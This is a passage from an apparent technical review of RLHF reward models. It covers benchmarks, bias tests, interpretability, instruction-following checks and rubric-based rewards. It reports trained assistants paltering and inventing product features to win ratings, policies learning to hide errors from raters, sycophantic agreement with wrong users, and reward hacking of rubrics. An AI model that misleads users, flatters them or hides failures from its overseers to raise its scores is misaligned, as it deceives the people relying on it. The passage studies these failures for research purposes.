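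Customers gave the top satisfaction rating to more than 80% of the trained model's answers, an increase of 48%. The researchers used a language model to look for four kinds of misleading language, and all four became more common in the shop. Unverified claims rose by 55.6%, and paltering (misleading people with statements that are literally true) rose by 57.8%. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios with 100 different assistants, the increases were only 8 to 10%.

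These categories are rather loose. When Liang and colleagues asked people to apply them, agreement was close to chance (Krippendorff's α between 0.03 and 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement). The language model matched the majority verdict 70 to 90% of the time, and always did when at least 80% of people agreed. That makes it a reasonable substitute for a majority verdict, but on many answers the majority was slim.

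The researchers also estimated how much worse customers' choices turned out when an answer contained each kind of talk, holding the other three constant. Paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 units of benefit before RLHF and 0.89 after it. The loss from unverified claims hardly changed, from 0.58 to 0.53, and vague qualifiers were no longer associated with a measurable loss. A customer can discount "may help in some cases", but can easily miss that an accurate list of a product's strengths leaves out the one feature they asked about.

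The increase from 11.8% to 67.9% is not an estimate of how often a commercial assistant invents features, because the shop was designed to make pleasing the customer conflict with telling the truth, and the language models are small. The increase does match what Lang and colleagues' model predicts when a rating depends on something the customer can't see. A customer who rated the assistant after the phone arrived would know whether the phone had 5G.

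### Giving raters help

The white lines in OpenAI's robot scene were a simple form of assisted rating. They changed only what the raters could see, not their goal or judgement. For text and code, researchers have tried using language models to split a task into checkable parts, write test cases, criticise an answer, or argue against each other in front of a human judge.

McAleese and colleagues (2024) state in their title that language-model critics help catch language-model bugs, and Khan and colleagues (2024) state in theirs that debating with more persuasive models leads to more truthful answers. But Wen and colleagues (2024) surveyed methods like these and found that most studies hadn't tested them on subtle, misleading errors. They name one exception, by Saunders and colleagues (2022). A critic that finds ordinary bugs may do much worse on the bugs left after a policy has trained against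 raters, since those are the ones the raters missed.

Giving raters partial help may also fail to change which behaviour training favours. In the CUDA example, suppose a checker alerts the rater to 80% of suppressed failures and never raises a false alarm. When there is no alert, a sensible rater becomes less suspicious and values the same log at 0 instead of −2. A suppressed failure then has an average apparent value of 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 0 = −4, the same as a failure the assistant logs openly. A checker that caught 70% would make the rater's judgements more accurate, but training would still favour hiding the error.

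## How to test what a reward model rewards

A reward model can score any text, so developers can look for errors before they train a policy against it. The simplest tests check whether good answers score higher than bad ones. Developers can also change one trait of an answer at a time, score every possible one-word reply, or examine the numbers the model computes before it produces a score.

### Accuracy on answers of known quality

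*RewardBench* (2024) was the first public benchmark for reward models. Each item has a prompt, a good answer and a bad answer, and a reward model passes if it gives the good answer the higher score. Within months, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to give worse results when used for RLHF.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts. About 70% are real users' requests that the team kept separate from the usual tests of finished models. Most prompts come with one correct answer and three incorrect ones, so guessing scores 25%. Five groups of prompts cover factuality, maths, safety, staying on topic and precise instruction following. A sixth has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward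 model should score "red" and "green" about equally, and both above any wrong answer.

For the instruction-following group, the team added a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u" to each prompt and used a program to check which answers obeyed it. Reward models did worst on this group. The leading one, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1% over all six groups but 66.3% on this one. Of the 21 top models, 15 scored between 35% and 50% on it. A developer who trains against one of these reward models can't count on its scores to reflect whether an answer keeps to the baker's 30-word limit.

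Malik and colleagues also tested whether benchmark scores predict results in use. They had a small model, Tülu 3 8B SFT, write 16 answers to each prompt in seven public tests, then selected the answer that each of 113 reward models scored highest. The average quality of the selected answers correlated strongly (0.87) with the reward models' benchmark scores. The correlation was weaker on IFEval, a test of verifiable instructions.

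Benchmark scores were much less predictive of results in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same small model with PPO against 17 reward models. Reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 gave similarly good results, provided they suited the policy. Some of the highest-scoring ones gave poor results because they started from a different model than the policy or were trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a top reward model instead of downloading the model itself. An experiment with one policy and 17 reward models is too small to establish a general rule, but it shows that the highest-scoring reward model isn't always the best choice.

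Developers can also measure how accurately a reward model predicts raters' held-out choices, though higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that it rewards better answers. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten models on HH-RLHF, and none exceeded an AUC of 0.74 from the text alone. When they added measurements of answer length, signs of a refusal, toxicity and similarity to the prompt, the best model reached 0.84. But if raters like length for its own sake, a model that predicts their choices better may just have learned that taste more thoroughly.

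### Why 90% accuracy can hide a consistent error

Suppose half of a reference model's answers are correct and, independently, 6% are padded. Raters always choose a correct answer over an incorrect one. Between two equally correct answers, they always choose the one without padding. The reward model gives 2 points for correctness, as it should, but also gives 0.5 points for padding.

A tester draws pairs of answers and discards any pair that matches in both correctness and padding. About 90% of the remaining pairs differ in correctness, and the reward model ranks all of these correctly because the 2 points for correctness outweigh the 0.5 for padding. The other 10% differ only in padding, and it ranks them all incorrectly. Its accuracy is therefore about 90%, far above the 60 to 75% that Lambert and Calandra gave as the usual maximum.

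Ideal training at β = 0.2 multiplies the odds of a padded answer by exp(0.5 / 0.2), or about 12. The share of padded answers rises from 6% to 44%, and at β = 0.1 it would reach 90%. Incorrect answers almost disappear in both cases, so the policy has improved on what most of the test measured.

If the tester now draws new pairs from the trained policy, nearly all the pairs that differ do so only in padding. The reward model hasn't changed, but it is wrong about nearly all of these pairs because training the policy has removed the differences it judges well. A larger test of the original kind would still have given 90%. To find the error before training, the tester needs pairs that differ only in padding.

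### Edited pairs and imperfect edits

Comparing the average scores of long and short answers in a dataset doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the long answers may also be more complete. A tester can instead ask a language model to rewrite each answer, changing only one trait, and measure how the score changes. But the rewrites usually change other traits too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) showed how badly these extra changes can distort the results and proposed a correction.

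One experiment added typing errors only to film reviews that began with a vowel. A sensible reward model's score should depend on the errors and not on the first letter. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also fixed the spelling without being asked, and the new version scored −5.6. From these two scores alone, an opening vowel appears to lower the score by 2 points.

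The correction is to rewrite the answer a second time, restoring the original trait, and to compare the two rewrites with each other:

effect of the trait = r(trait removed, then restored) − r(trait removed).

If an answer lacks the trait, the tester adds it, then removes it, and subtracts the second rewrite's score from the first's. In the example, the second rewrite began with a vowel again but had no typing errors, and it also scored −5.6. The estimated effect is therefore zero, as it should be. When the researchers put typing errors into a growing share of words, the estimate from single rewrites drifted further from zero, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed close to it. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

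Reber and colleagues prove that the method works if the rewriter's unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions and their effect on the score simply adds to that of everything else. Spelling corrections meet the first condition because GPT-4o makes them whichever way it is rewriting. Rewrites that change length may not meet it, because a model might add an example when told to lengthen an answer but drop a warning when told to shorten it.

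For several leading reward models, double rewriting gave much smaller estimates of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than simple averages did. Reber and colleagues conclude that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive measurement. One reward model, whose developers had tried to remove this bias, had improved less than it seemed and may have started to penalise complexity.

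Training may still make responses longer, even if length itself doesn't affect the score. Like the headings in the earlier example, length can increase because it accompanies something that does. Double rewriting tests only whether the reward model rewards length itself. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how such sensitivities carry over to a trained policy.

### Scoring every one-word answer

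Edited pairs can test only the traits that somebody thought of. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) avoided choosing traits in advance. They used reward models to score every possible single-token reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and ranked the replies from best to worst. The vocabulary, which includes words, word fragments, emoji and bits of computer code, has about 128,000 tokens for reward models built on Meta's Llama 3 and about 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2.

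The scan covered ten high-ranking open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The rankings they produced differed a great deal, even between models from the same developer, so one good reward model can't simply replace another. The models tended to overvalue common tokens. Scores varied more among words with positive associations than among words with negative ones, but this reversed when the question was framed negatively.

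The most worrying results were among the lowest-scoring words. In one Gemma-based model, "blacks" scored −9.25, close to "killers" and "massacres", while the top word, "LOVE", scored 4.56. Christian and colleagues found that reward models systematically marked down references to several groups, including gay people and Jews. They suggest that harmlessness training may have caused this unintentionally. That is plausible if the training comparisons mention these groups mostly in hateful answers, which raters rightly reject. The reward model could then learn to penalise the groups' names as well as the hateful content.

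A scan like this is exhaustive only for one-token answers. Very few comparisons in the training data include such answers, so the scores may partly reflect how a reward model handles unfamiliar input. The team used a search algorithm to extend some of the findings to longer sequences, but no search can cover every possible 150-word answer. The low score for a group's name is still a useful warning, because testers can use it to choose which longer answers to try next.

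### Values inherited from the base model

The choice of base model accounted for more than a quarter of the variation between the ten rankings. Developers usually build a reward model by taking an existing language model, the base model, and replacing the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a score. One developer trained two reward models on the same comparisons, one based on Gemma and the other on Llama. On the question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

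*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this was a pattern. The researchers used psychologists' word lists for "agency", which covers individual goals (success, skills), and "communion", which covers relationships (family, friendship). They had reward models score these words as replies to 54 versions of the question, half about the greatest thing ever and half about the worst. For the greatest thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. These differences reversed for the worst thing. They were of medium size (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43).

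The same split appeared in the language models before any reward training, both in their chat versions and in the versions that had only had pretraining. To compare two language models directly, the team used the relation behind DPO, in which the log of the ratio between two models' probabilities acts as a score. On its own, this ratio gives extreme values to junk tokens that neither model would ever produce. The team therefore weighted it by how likely the models were to produce each token:

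½ (p + q) × (log q − log p),

where p and q are the token's probabilities under the Gemma and Llama models. In the main comparison, "Freedom" came top out of 85,517 tokens, and "Love" came last but one, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, and the gap generally grew with the size of the models.

The team also trained its own reward models from both families on identical data. The difference appeared again and was surprisingly persistent when they varied the source and number of comparisons. This fits the earlier point that a set of comparisons usually leaves several scores equally plausible. The base model helps determine which of them training finds, so some of what a reward model rewards doesn't come from raters.

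One-word replies are weak evidence of how far a trained policy would shift, but the result complicates the advice to match the reward model to the policy. A developer who trains a Llama policy against a Llama-based reward model may get better results on public tests, but both models would start with the same leaning, so neither would correct the other.

### Looking inside the reward model

Movva and colleagues applied a sparse autoencoder to the differences between answers. The same tool can break down a reward model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text, into features. An experimenter can then delete one feature and measure how much the score changes. This tests the feature's causal effect on the score without needing a perfect rewrite of the text.

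In an open reward model with about 7 billion parameters, features for web addresses and for "I don't know" lowered the score. Features for a polite exchange of thanks, and for admitting that the user was right, raised it. Adding an unprompted "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct statement about France's capital also raised the score. The training data probably explain the lower scores for web addresses. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons, "https://" appeared only in the rejected answer 940 times and only in the chosen answer 199 times. Many of those links may well have been invented, but lowering the score for web addresses is still a problem when a user asks for a link.

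Deleting these features often closed only part of the gap in score, so other parts of the model also contributed to the same preference. The search covered just the 2,000 pairs with the largest differences in score, so it would have missed features that matter only when the scores are closer.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built the features into the reward model itself. They trained an autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using about a billion tokens of ordinary text. They then discarded the later layers and calculated the score as a weighted sum,

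r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …,

where z is how active each feature is and w is its weight. At most about 0.3% of the features can be active for any answer. Training on ordinary comparisons sets the weights, and GPT-4o describes each feature after reading texts that activate it. One feature with a positive weight responds to ethical considerations such as privacy, another to calculations and programming.

A developer can change what this model rewards by editing a feature's weight, and answers that don't activate that feature keep their old scores. When Zhang and colleagues altered some safety-related weights, scores shifted as intended on the target data and hardly changed on other data. The design doesn't seem to reduce accuracy much. A 4-billion-parameter version scored 73.8% on RewardBench 2, slightly higher than a conventional Skywork model with 8 billion parameters.

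A feature's weight doesn't necessarily show what raters prefer. The programming feature has a positive weight, but it is probably active in both answers to a coding question. If it adds the same amount to each score, it doesn't affect which answer scores higher, so the weight doesn't show that raters like code. The feature descriptions also depend on how GPT-4o interpreted a sample of texts, and a feature labelled "ethical considerations" might respond to the vocabulary of ethics more than to ethical conduct.

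### Five reward models and a linear correction

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, combined edited pairs with a change to the reward model's activations. They tested five reward models. Three come from Skywork, including the leader on RewardBench 2, and one comes from the Allen Institute for AI. The fifth is an older, much weaker model based on DeBERTa, a language model from before the chatbot era.

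The length test used school maths problems. Each problem had a concise correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer (184 words) and a verbose rewrite of the correct one (477 words). A reward model that ignores length should score the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer is concise or verbose.

To test for overconfidence, the team put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer and measured how much less often a correct answer then beat an incorrect one. To test for sycophancy, they added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. They counted only questions that the reward model got right without the suggestion, so that agreeing with the user couldn't be mistaken for reasonable doubt.

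| Reward model | Correct answer wins, concise | Correct answer wins, verbose | Loss from hedging (points) | Agrees with wrong user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 | 31% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 | 24% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 | 43% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 | 58% |
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 | 63% |

The old model shows the classic length bias. It can't tell right from wrong answers of similar length, but it usually picks the correct answer when that answer is much longer. The four newer models err in the opposite direction, which Fein and colleagues attribute to attempts to remove the old bias from the training data. These results call for some caution because the verbose answers are single rewrites and may differ from the concise ones in more than length, a problem Reber and colleagues identified.

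The penalty for hedging also applied to wrong answers, where admitting doubt ought to help. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged version of a wrong answer above the blunt version only 2.4% of the time. A policy trained on such scores would learn to sound confident whether or not it was right.

Answer order mattered too. The team moved the correct option around in multiple-choice questions and in lists within ordinary sentences. The old model favoured the last option, while the newer ones generally favoured the first over the last. On one set of maths questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across positions was 28 points for the old model and up to 17 points for the newer ones.

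The last test concerned style. For 4,800 answers written by 24 language models, the team measured how typical each answer was of a particular model's writing, compared with nine others, and correlated this with the reward models' scores. The average correlation was weak, around 0.1 in either direction, but all five reward models favoured text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. Familiarity with their own base model can't explain this, because the Llama-based reward models favoured it too. The correlations can't rule out that answers in that style were simply better.

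### Which biases the correction removed

To correct a bias, Fein and colleagues averaged the final-layer activations of answers with a trait, such as verbosity, and subtracted the average for answers without it. The difference, scaled to length 1, is a direction p in the space of activations. They then removed that direction from the activation h of every answer before the reward model calculated its score:

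h′ = h − α (p · h) p.

With α = 1, nothing of the direction remains. The method requires no retraining and only a few hundred labelled examples for most traits.

It worked well for length in most of the newer models. AllenAI-Llama-8B chose verbose correct answers 75.5% of the time, up from 56.2%, and Skywork-Qwen-8B rose from 71.0% to 81.4%. Skywork-Llama-8B hardly changed. The old model fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, so without its length bias it was no better than guessing.

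The correction also removed nearly all of the penalty for hedging. Afterwards, the reward models still scored direct answers higher on questions they got right, but mostly scored hedged answers higher on questions they got wrong. The activations apparently contained some information about when the model was likely to be mistaken, which the general penalty for hedging had hidden.

A related test labelled correct answers as low, medium or high confidence and checked whether the label a reward model favoured correlated with the model's accuracy. Removing the direction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B. For Skywork-Llama-8B, removing all of it cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, and removing half made no real difference. Developers therefore have to tune how much of the direction to remove for each reward model. Results for answer order were also uneven. The old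 model's variation on the maths questions fell from 28 points to 4, but Skywork-Llama-8B's multiple-choice results stayed the same.

The correction did not reliably fix sycophancy. On BigBench, a mixed set of reasoning questions, removing the direction for agreement cut Skywork-Qwen-8B's agreement with wrong users from 36.5% to 16.0%. But it also cut agreement from 57.0% to 16.8% on questions where the user was right and the reward model was wrong. On maths questions, AllenAI-Llama-8B agreed with wrong users more often after the correction.

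A further check suggests why. The team trained linear classifiers to distinguish activations for agreement with a correct user from those for agreement with an incorrect one. The classifiers' AUC was only 0.49 to 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing. If these reward models represent both kinds of agreement in much the same way, subtracting a single direction can't remove agreement with incorrect users while keeping agreement with correct ones.

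Fein and colleagues also classify style as resistant to linear correction, but the evidence for this is weaker. Removing a single direction reduced the AUC of classifiers that detect style from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62. By that measure, a single direction captured style at least as completely as one did length.

The corrections barely reduced general accuracy. Correcting for length, order and hedging together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%, but the formal test allowed a loss of up to 5 points, about the spread among the top five reward models on the leaderboard. The team also had each reward model choose the best of 64 answers to new maths problems, with and without the length correction. The correction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, almost entirely because the old model improved. The four newer models changed by at most 0.2 points, so length bias,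 which had lowered their scores by up to 25 points on specially built pairs, made almost no difference when they chose among a model's ordinary answers.

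## Checking and rewarding instruction following directly

InstructGPT's human raters recorded whether answers met explicit constraints. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) used programs to check such constraints, so a friendly tone can't affect the result.

The IFEval benchmark has 541 prompts and 25 types of verifiable instruction, such as a maximum number of words, an exact number of bullet points or a ban on commas. The researchers added one to three constraints to each basic request, removed contradictory combinations and edited the resulting prompts by hand.

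Strict scoring runs each check on the answer as the model wrote it. Loose scoring runs it on eight versions: the original, and copies that remove the first line, the last line, the asterisks that mark bold type, or any combination of these. The answer passes if any version does. This lets an answer pass when its only fault is an opening line such as "Sure, here it is:". It also wrongly passes some overlong answers, because deleting a line can bring them under the limit. In 2023, GPT-4 met every constraint in 76.9% of prompts by strict scoring and 79.3% by loose scoring.

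By 2025 even some models with 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik et al., 2025) argues that most models had overfitted to IFEval's small set of constraints, and at least one developer had generated training data from IFEval's list. The paper's replacement benchmark, IFBench, combines 300 unreleased prompts from real users with 58 new types of constraint. One requires the response to contain two statements for every question. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet all scored below 50%. Those scores date from mid-2025 and are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, but the gap between the two benchmarks is a good reason to distrust a high IFEval score on its own.

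Neither benchmark checks whether the answer is any good. One IFEval prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, in fewer than 487 words, and an answer with the wrong name would pass if it met the word limit. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centric models, partly addresses this by giving zero to answers that are incoherent, repetitive or in the wrong language, however many constraints they meet, but this rule doesn't catch factual errors such as the wrong name.

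### An obedient answer against an attractive one

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, tested whether automated judges can pick the answer that follows the instruction when the other answer is more attractive. Their benchmark, LLMBar, has 419 pairs of answers, and in each pair only one answer follows the instruction. They took 100 of these pairs from existing preference data, editing or discarding any pair in which neither answer was objectively better.

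The other 319 pairs are adversarial. For the largest group, the researchers took an instruction, found a similar but different one, and had a weak model answer the first. The rival answer came from a stronger source and responded to the second instruction, so it tends to read better but does the wrong task. They then dropped the pairs that judges based on ChatGPT mostly got right and checked the rest by hand.

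Two of the researchers who had not built the set judged a sample of 80 pairs and agreed on 94% of them. When asked only to pick the better answer, GPT-4 chose the one that followed the instruction in 93.5% of the natural pairs but only 73.1% of the adversarial ones. A reward model trained on human choices favoured that answer in 70.0% of the natural pairs and 38.0% of the adversarial ones, where it usually scored the attractive answer higher.

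The 38% doesn't estimate how often this happens in ordinary data, because the team selected pairs that fool judges. But the 70% on natural pairs is also poor, since experts find these pairs clear-cut. The judges are old, but reward models from 2025 still scored lowest on precise instructions in RewardBench 2.

Adding a few rules to GPT-4's prompt, including one to prioritise honest execution of the instruction, raised its accuracy on the adversarial pairs to 80.8%. Part of its error therefore came from not being told what to prioritise, rather than from being unable to spot answers that didn't follow the instruction. Asking it to reason before deciding lowered accuracy to 76.6%, because it often leaned further towards the polished answer as it reasoned. Human raters who aren't told to prioritise the instruction may well favour the polished answer too, though LLMBar didn't test this.

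### Where preference and compliance part

Two sets of experiments measured both compliance and preference on the same models before and after training. Pyatkin and colleagues used Tülu 3 8B, and Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. Preference is the win rate on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares each answer with one from a fixed rival model. The figures are percentages and are comparable only within each half of the table.

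| Model and training | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, imitation only | 72.8 | 12.4 |
| … then DPO on preferences | 81.1 | 33.5 |
| … then rewards for meeting constraints | 92.2 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.5 | 33.5 |
| … then DPO on a reward model's choices | 68.0 | 44.8 |
| … then DPO on checklist scores | 72.6 | 36.2 |

Preference training raised both win rate and compliance for Tülu, which had previously been trained only to imitate example answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been through its developer's post-training, and further training on a Skywork reward model's choices raised its win rate by 11 points but cut its compliance by 4.5. Two models with different training data can't establish a rule, but the pattern is plausible. Early on, the answers that lose comparisons are often bad, sometimes because they ignore the request. Later, most answers are decent,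 so style decides more of the comparisons.

Qwen's compliance didn't fall under loose scoring, where it went from 75.0% to 75.8%. Loose scoring disregards only first lines, last lines and asterisks, so many of the new failures were probably answers that would have passed without an introduction, a closing remark or bold type. This is an inference from averages, not a count of failures, but it fits what raters reward in Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF.

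The damage was also limited to exact constraints. On InFoBench, where a language model checks an answer against each requirement in the prompt, the Skywork-trained model's score rose from 78.1% to 82.0%. A developer who tested only general requirements would have concluded that training against the reward model improved instruction following.

Training by imitation can also produce such a split. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data* (2026) reports that choosing a smaller, better set of example answers raised scores for knowledge and answer quality but not for IFEval.

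### Rewarding what a program can check

The programs that check responses in IFEval can also supply the reward in training. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It is best known from mathematics and coding, where a program compares the final answer with a known one or runs tests.

Pyatkin and colleagues took prompts from Tülu 3's training data and attached up to six constraints to each, avoiding combinations they had listed as contradictory. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt. A program checked which constraints each answer met, and the reward was a weighted sum of those constraints. The GRPO algorithm then raised the probability of answers that scored above the average for their prompt.

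Compliance also rose on IFBench, from 25.5% to 44.6%, although none of its constraints had appeared in training. Length constraints like the baker's had been the model's weakest category on IFEval, and the share it met rose from 68.6% to 89.3% after this training. Training on more varied constraints helped, as did training on a wider range of values than the test used. A model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20.

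The team used the same checks to build pairs for DPO, each with one answer that met every constraint and one that didn't. From the same starting model, DPO reached 79.7% on IFEval and GRPO reached 89.7%. One handicap for DPO was that the five models supplying answers met every constraint on only 6 to 26% of prompts, mostly the same easy ones.

After this training, Tülu's AlpacaEval win rate fell from 33.5% to 21.3%. When GPT-4.1 graded the answers against the requests with the constraints removed, it gave higher grades to the answers from before the training. In one extreme case, a user asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices and added several constraints, including keywords and highlighted passages. The model repeated the keywords in bold and never attempted the calculation. A Qwen base model trained on constraints alone reached 53.7% on IFBench but won only 1.1% of AlpacaEval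 comparisons, partly because it had never learned to be an assistant.

Pyatkin and colleagues' remedy brings the preference score back. With V for the reward from the checks, S for the preference score and α for a threshold, the final reward F is

F = V + 1 if V > 0 and S > α

F = V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S ≤ α

F = V if V ≤ 0.

An answer earns a bonus only if it meets a constraint and the reward model rates it above the threshold, which the team set near the reward model's average score. The AlpacaEval win rate recovered to 31.6%, and the IFEval score was 86.1%. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the loss in instruction following as slight. That is fair for IFEval but generous for IFBench, where the model trained on the mixed reward scored 30% and so kept less than a quarter of the gain. This run stopped after 1,100 steps, and longer training might have recovered some of the lost gain.

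### Checklists, rubrics and written principles

To cover qualities that no program can check, Viswanathan and colleagues turn each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, in four steps.

1. Small models write answers of varying quality, and a 72-billion-parameter model lists the ways they could fail. Each item gets a weight from 0 to 100.
2. The policy writes two answers to the prompt. The large model gives each answer 25 marks out of 100 on each item, and the method averages them.
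3. Where the large model is confident that code can test an item exactly, it writes a program, whose verdict counts for half of that item's mark.
4. The weighted average of the items decides which answer is "chosen" and which "rejected" for DPO. Only the 40% of pairs that differ most on some item go into training.

The method improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all five benchmarks tested, which none of the alternatives did. It did better than the Skywork reward model on exact constraints but 8.6 points worse on AlpacaEval, so whether checklists are "better than reward models" depends on what a developer wants. It gained only 0.1 points on IFEval's strict scoring, but 2.3 points on its loose scoring and 3.9 points on FollowBench, a test with up to five levels of added constraints.

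The large grader alone can't explain this. When the same model marked answers without a checklist, strict compliance fell from 72.5% to 68.9%. One prompt asked for a Spanish translation of "Hello how are you doing?" A correct translation and a string of garbled fragments in several scripts both passed the program that tested for Spanish, and the grader without a checklist gave both 100. With the checklist, it gave the translation 95.2 and the fragments 0.

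A rubric is much the same thing with more emphasis on content. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, working from a reference answer. The reward is

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …),

where c is 1 if a grader model finds that the answer meets a criterion and 0 if not. The team set the weights w by hand, at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall, 0.7 for important points and 0.3 for optional ones. A verifiable reward is the special case with a single criterion and a known right answer. In a second version, the grader reads the whole rubric and gives one overall mark, which worked better but hides the weights inside the grader.

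The best version improved on direct grading by up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Both are relative gains, and the rival was a language model's mark out of ten, not a reward model trained on comparisons. A smaller experiment on HealthBench separates the contributions of the rubric and the reference answer:

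| | No reference answer | With reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct mark out of ten | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

Either one adds about 8 points, and the two together add 12. Rubrics written by people did about as well as those written by a model with a reference answer, at 34.8%. The HealthBench results make the method look somewhat better than it is, because HealthBench also marks answers by rubric and, in the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in both training and testing.

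Written principles came before either method. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model judges answers by a fixed list of principles, and its critiques and choices replace some of the raters' comparisons. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe the principles as a prior distribution over criteria, P(R), and a rubric for prompt x as a draw from P(R | x). A rubric can therefore include a requirement specific to its prompt, such as a 30-word limit, which a general principle like "be helpful" leaves out.

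Viswanathan and colleagues tested feedback on four fixed qualities, including instruction following, though they didn't test Constitutional AI. Strict compliance on IFEval fell to 69.1%, compared with 68.0% for the Skywork reward model, while the AlpacaEval win rate hardly changed. Gunjal and colleagues also found that a generic rubric did worse than rubrics written for each question. Naming instruction following as a principle isn't enough if the grader must still work out what each instruction requires.

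### The bread question under each score

Suppose the model can give the baker four answers: the short and long ones from before, the useless "For a better texture", and a 22-word correction. The long answer explains both rises. The correction reads, "Many breads rise only once. A second rise, after shaping presses gas out, restores volume and gives a finer, more even crumb." The preference scores in the table are invented.

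Rubric 1 scores a response on whether it explains the purpose of the second rise (weight 1.0), uses at most 30 words (1.0), notes that many breads rise only once (0.9) and explains the purpose of the first rise (0.7). Rubric 2 scores a response on whether it explains the purpose of the second rise (1.0), explains the purpose of the first (0.7), gives a practical tip (0.7) and uses at most 30 words (0.3).

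| Answer | Preference score | Word-limit check | Rubric 1 | Rubric 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, 29 words | 0.6 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Long, 150 words | 1.1 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| "For a better texture" | −2.0 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Correction, 22 words | 0.5 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.48 |

The preference score ranks the long answer first. The word-limit check ranks it last but gives the other three the same score. At β = 0.2, ideal training on that check alone multiplies the odds of each compliant answer over the long one by e⁵, or about 148, but doesn't change the odds between the useless answer and the short one. With a threshold of 0, Pyatkin's mixed reward gives 2 to the short answer and the correction, 0.5 to the useless answer and 0 to the long one. This order is sensible, though the reward adds nothing for telling the baker about her mistake.

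Rubric 1 rewards it because the rubric's author knew about bread and took the word limit seriously. Rubric 2 looks just as reasonable, but it gives the 150-word response a higher score.

### Satisfying the list

Many real rubrics lean the same way as Rubric 2. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, classified nearly 13,000 rubric items and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could ramble or mislead.

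A team including Gunjal trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical rubrics with a strong grader. Three frontier models then compared its answers from before and after training. They chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but chose the original model's on 78.4% when judging without it. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85.

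The rubric-free verdict is an overall preference, and earlier sections gave reasons to distrust those. It is more credible here because the judges marked the longer, fuller answers down, the opposite of the usual bias, and a separate count found that incorrect claims had become more common. The evidence that the rubrics' one-sided weights caused this is correlational, and the team ran each configuration only once.

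A weak grader adds errors of its own. The researchers also trained with GPT-4o-mini, the grader from *Rubrics as Rewards*, and examined the criteria it newly credited at each stage. In medicine, the three frontier models unanimously rejected 39% of these new credits early in training and 65% by the end. With the stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both graders typically erred by crediting an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion, or that mentioned the right topic without making the required claim.

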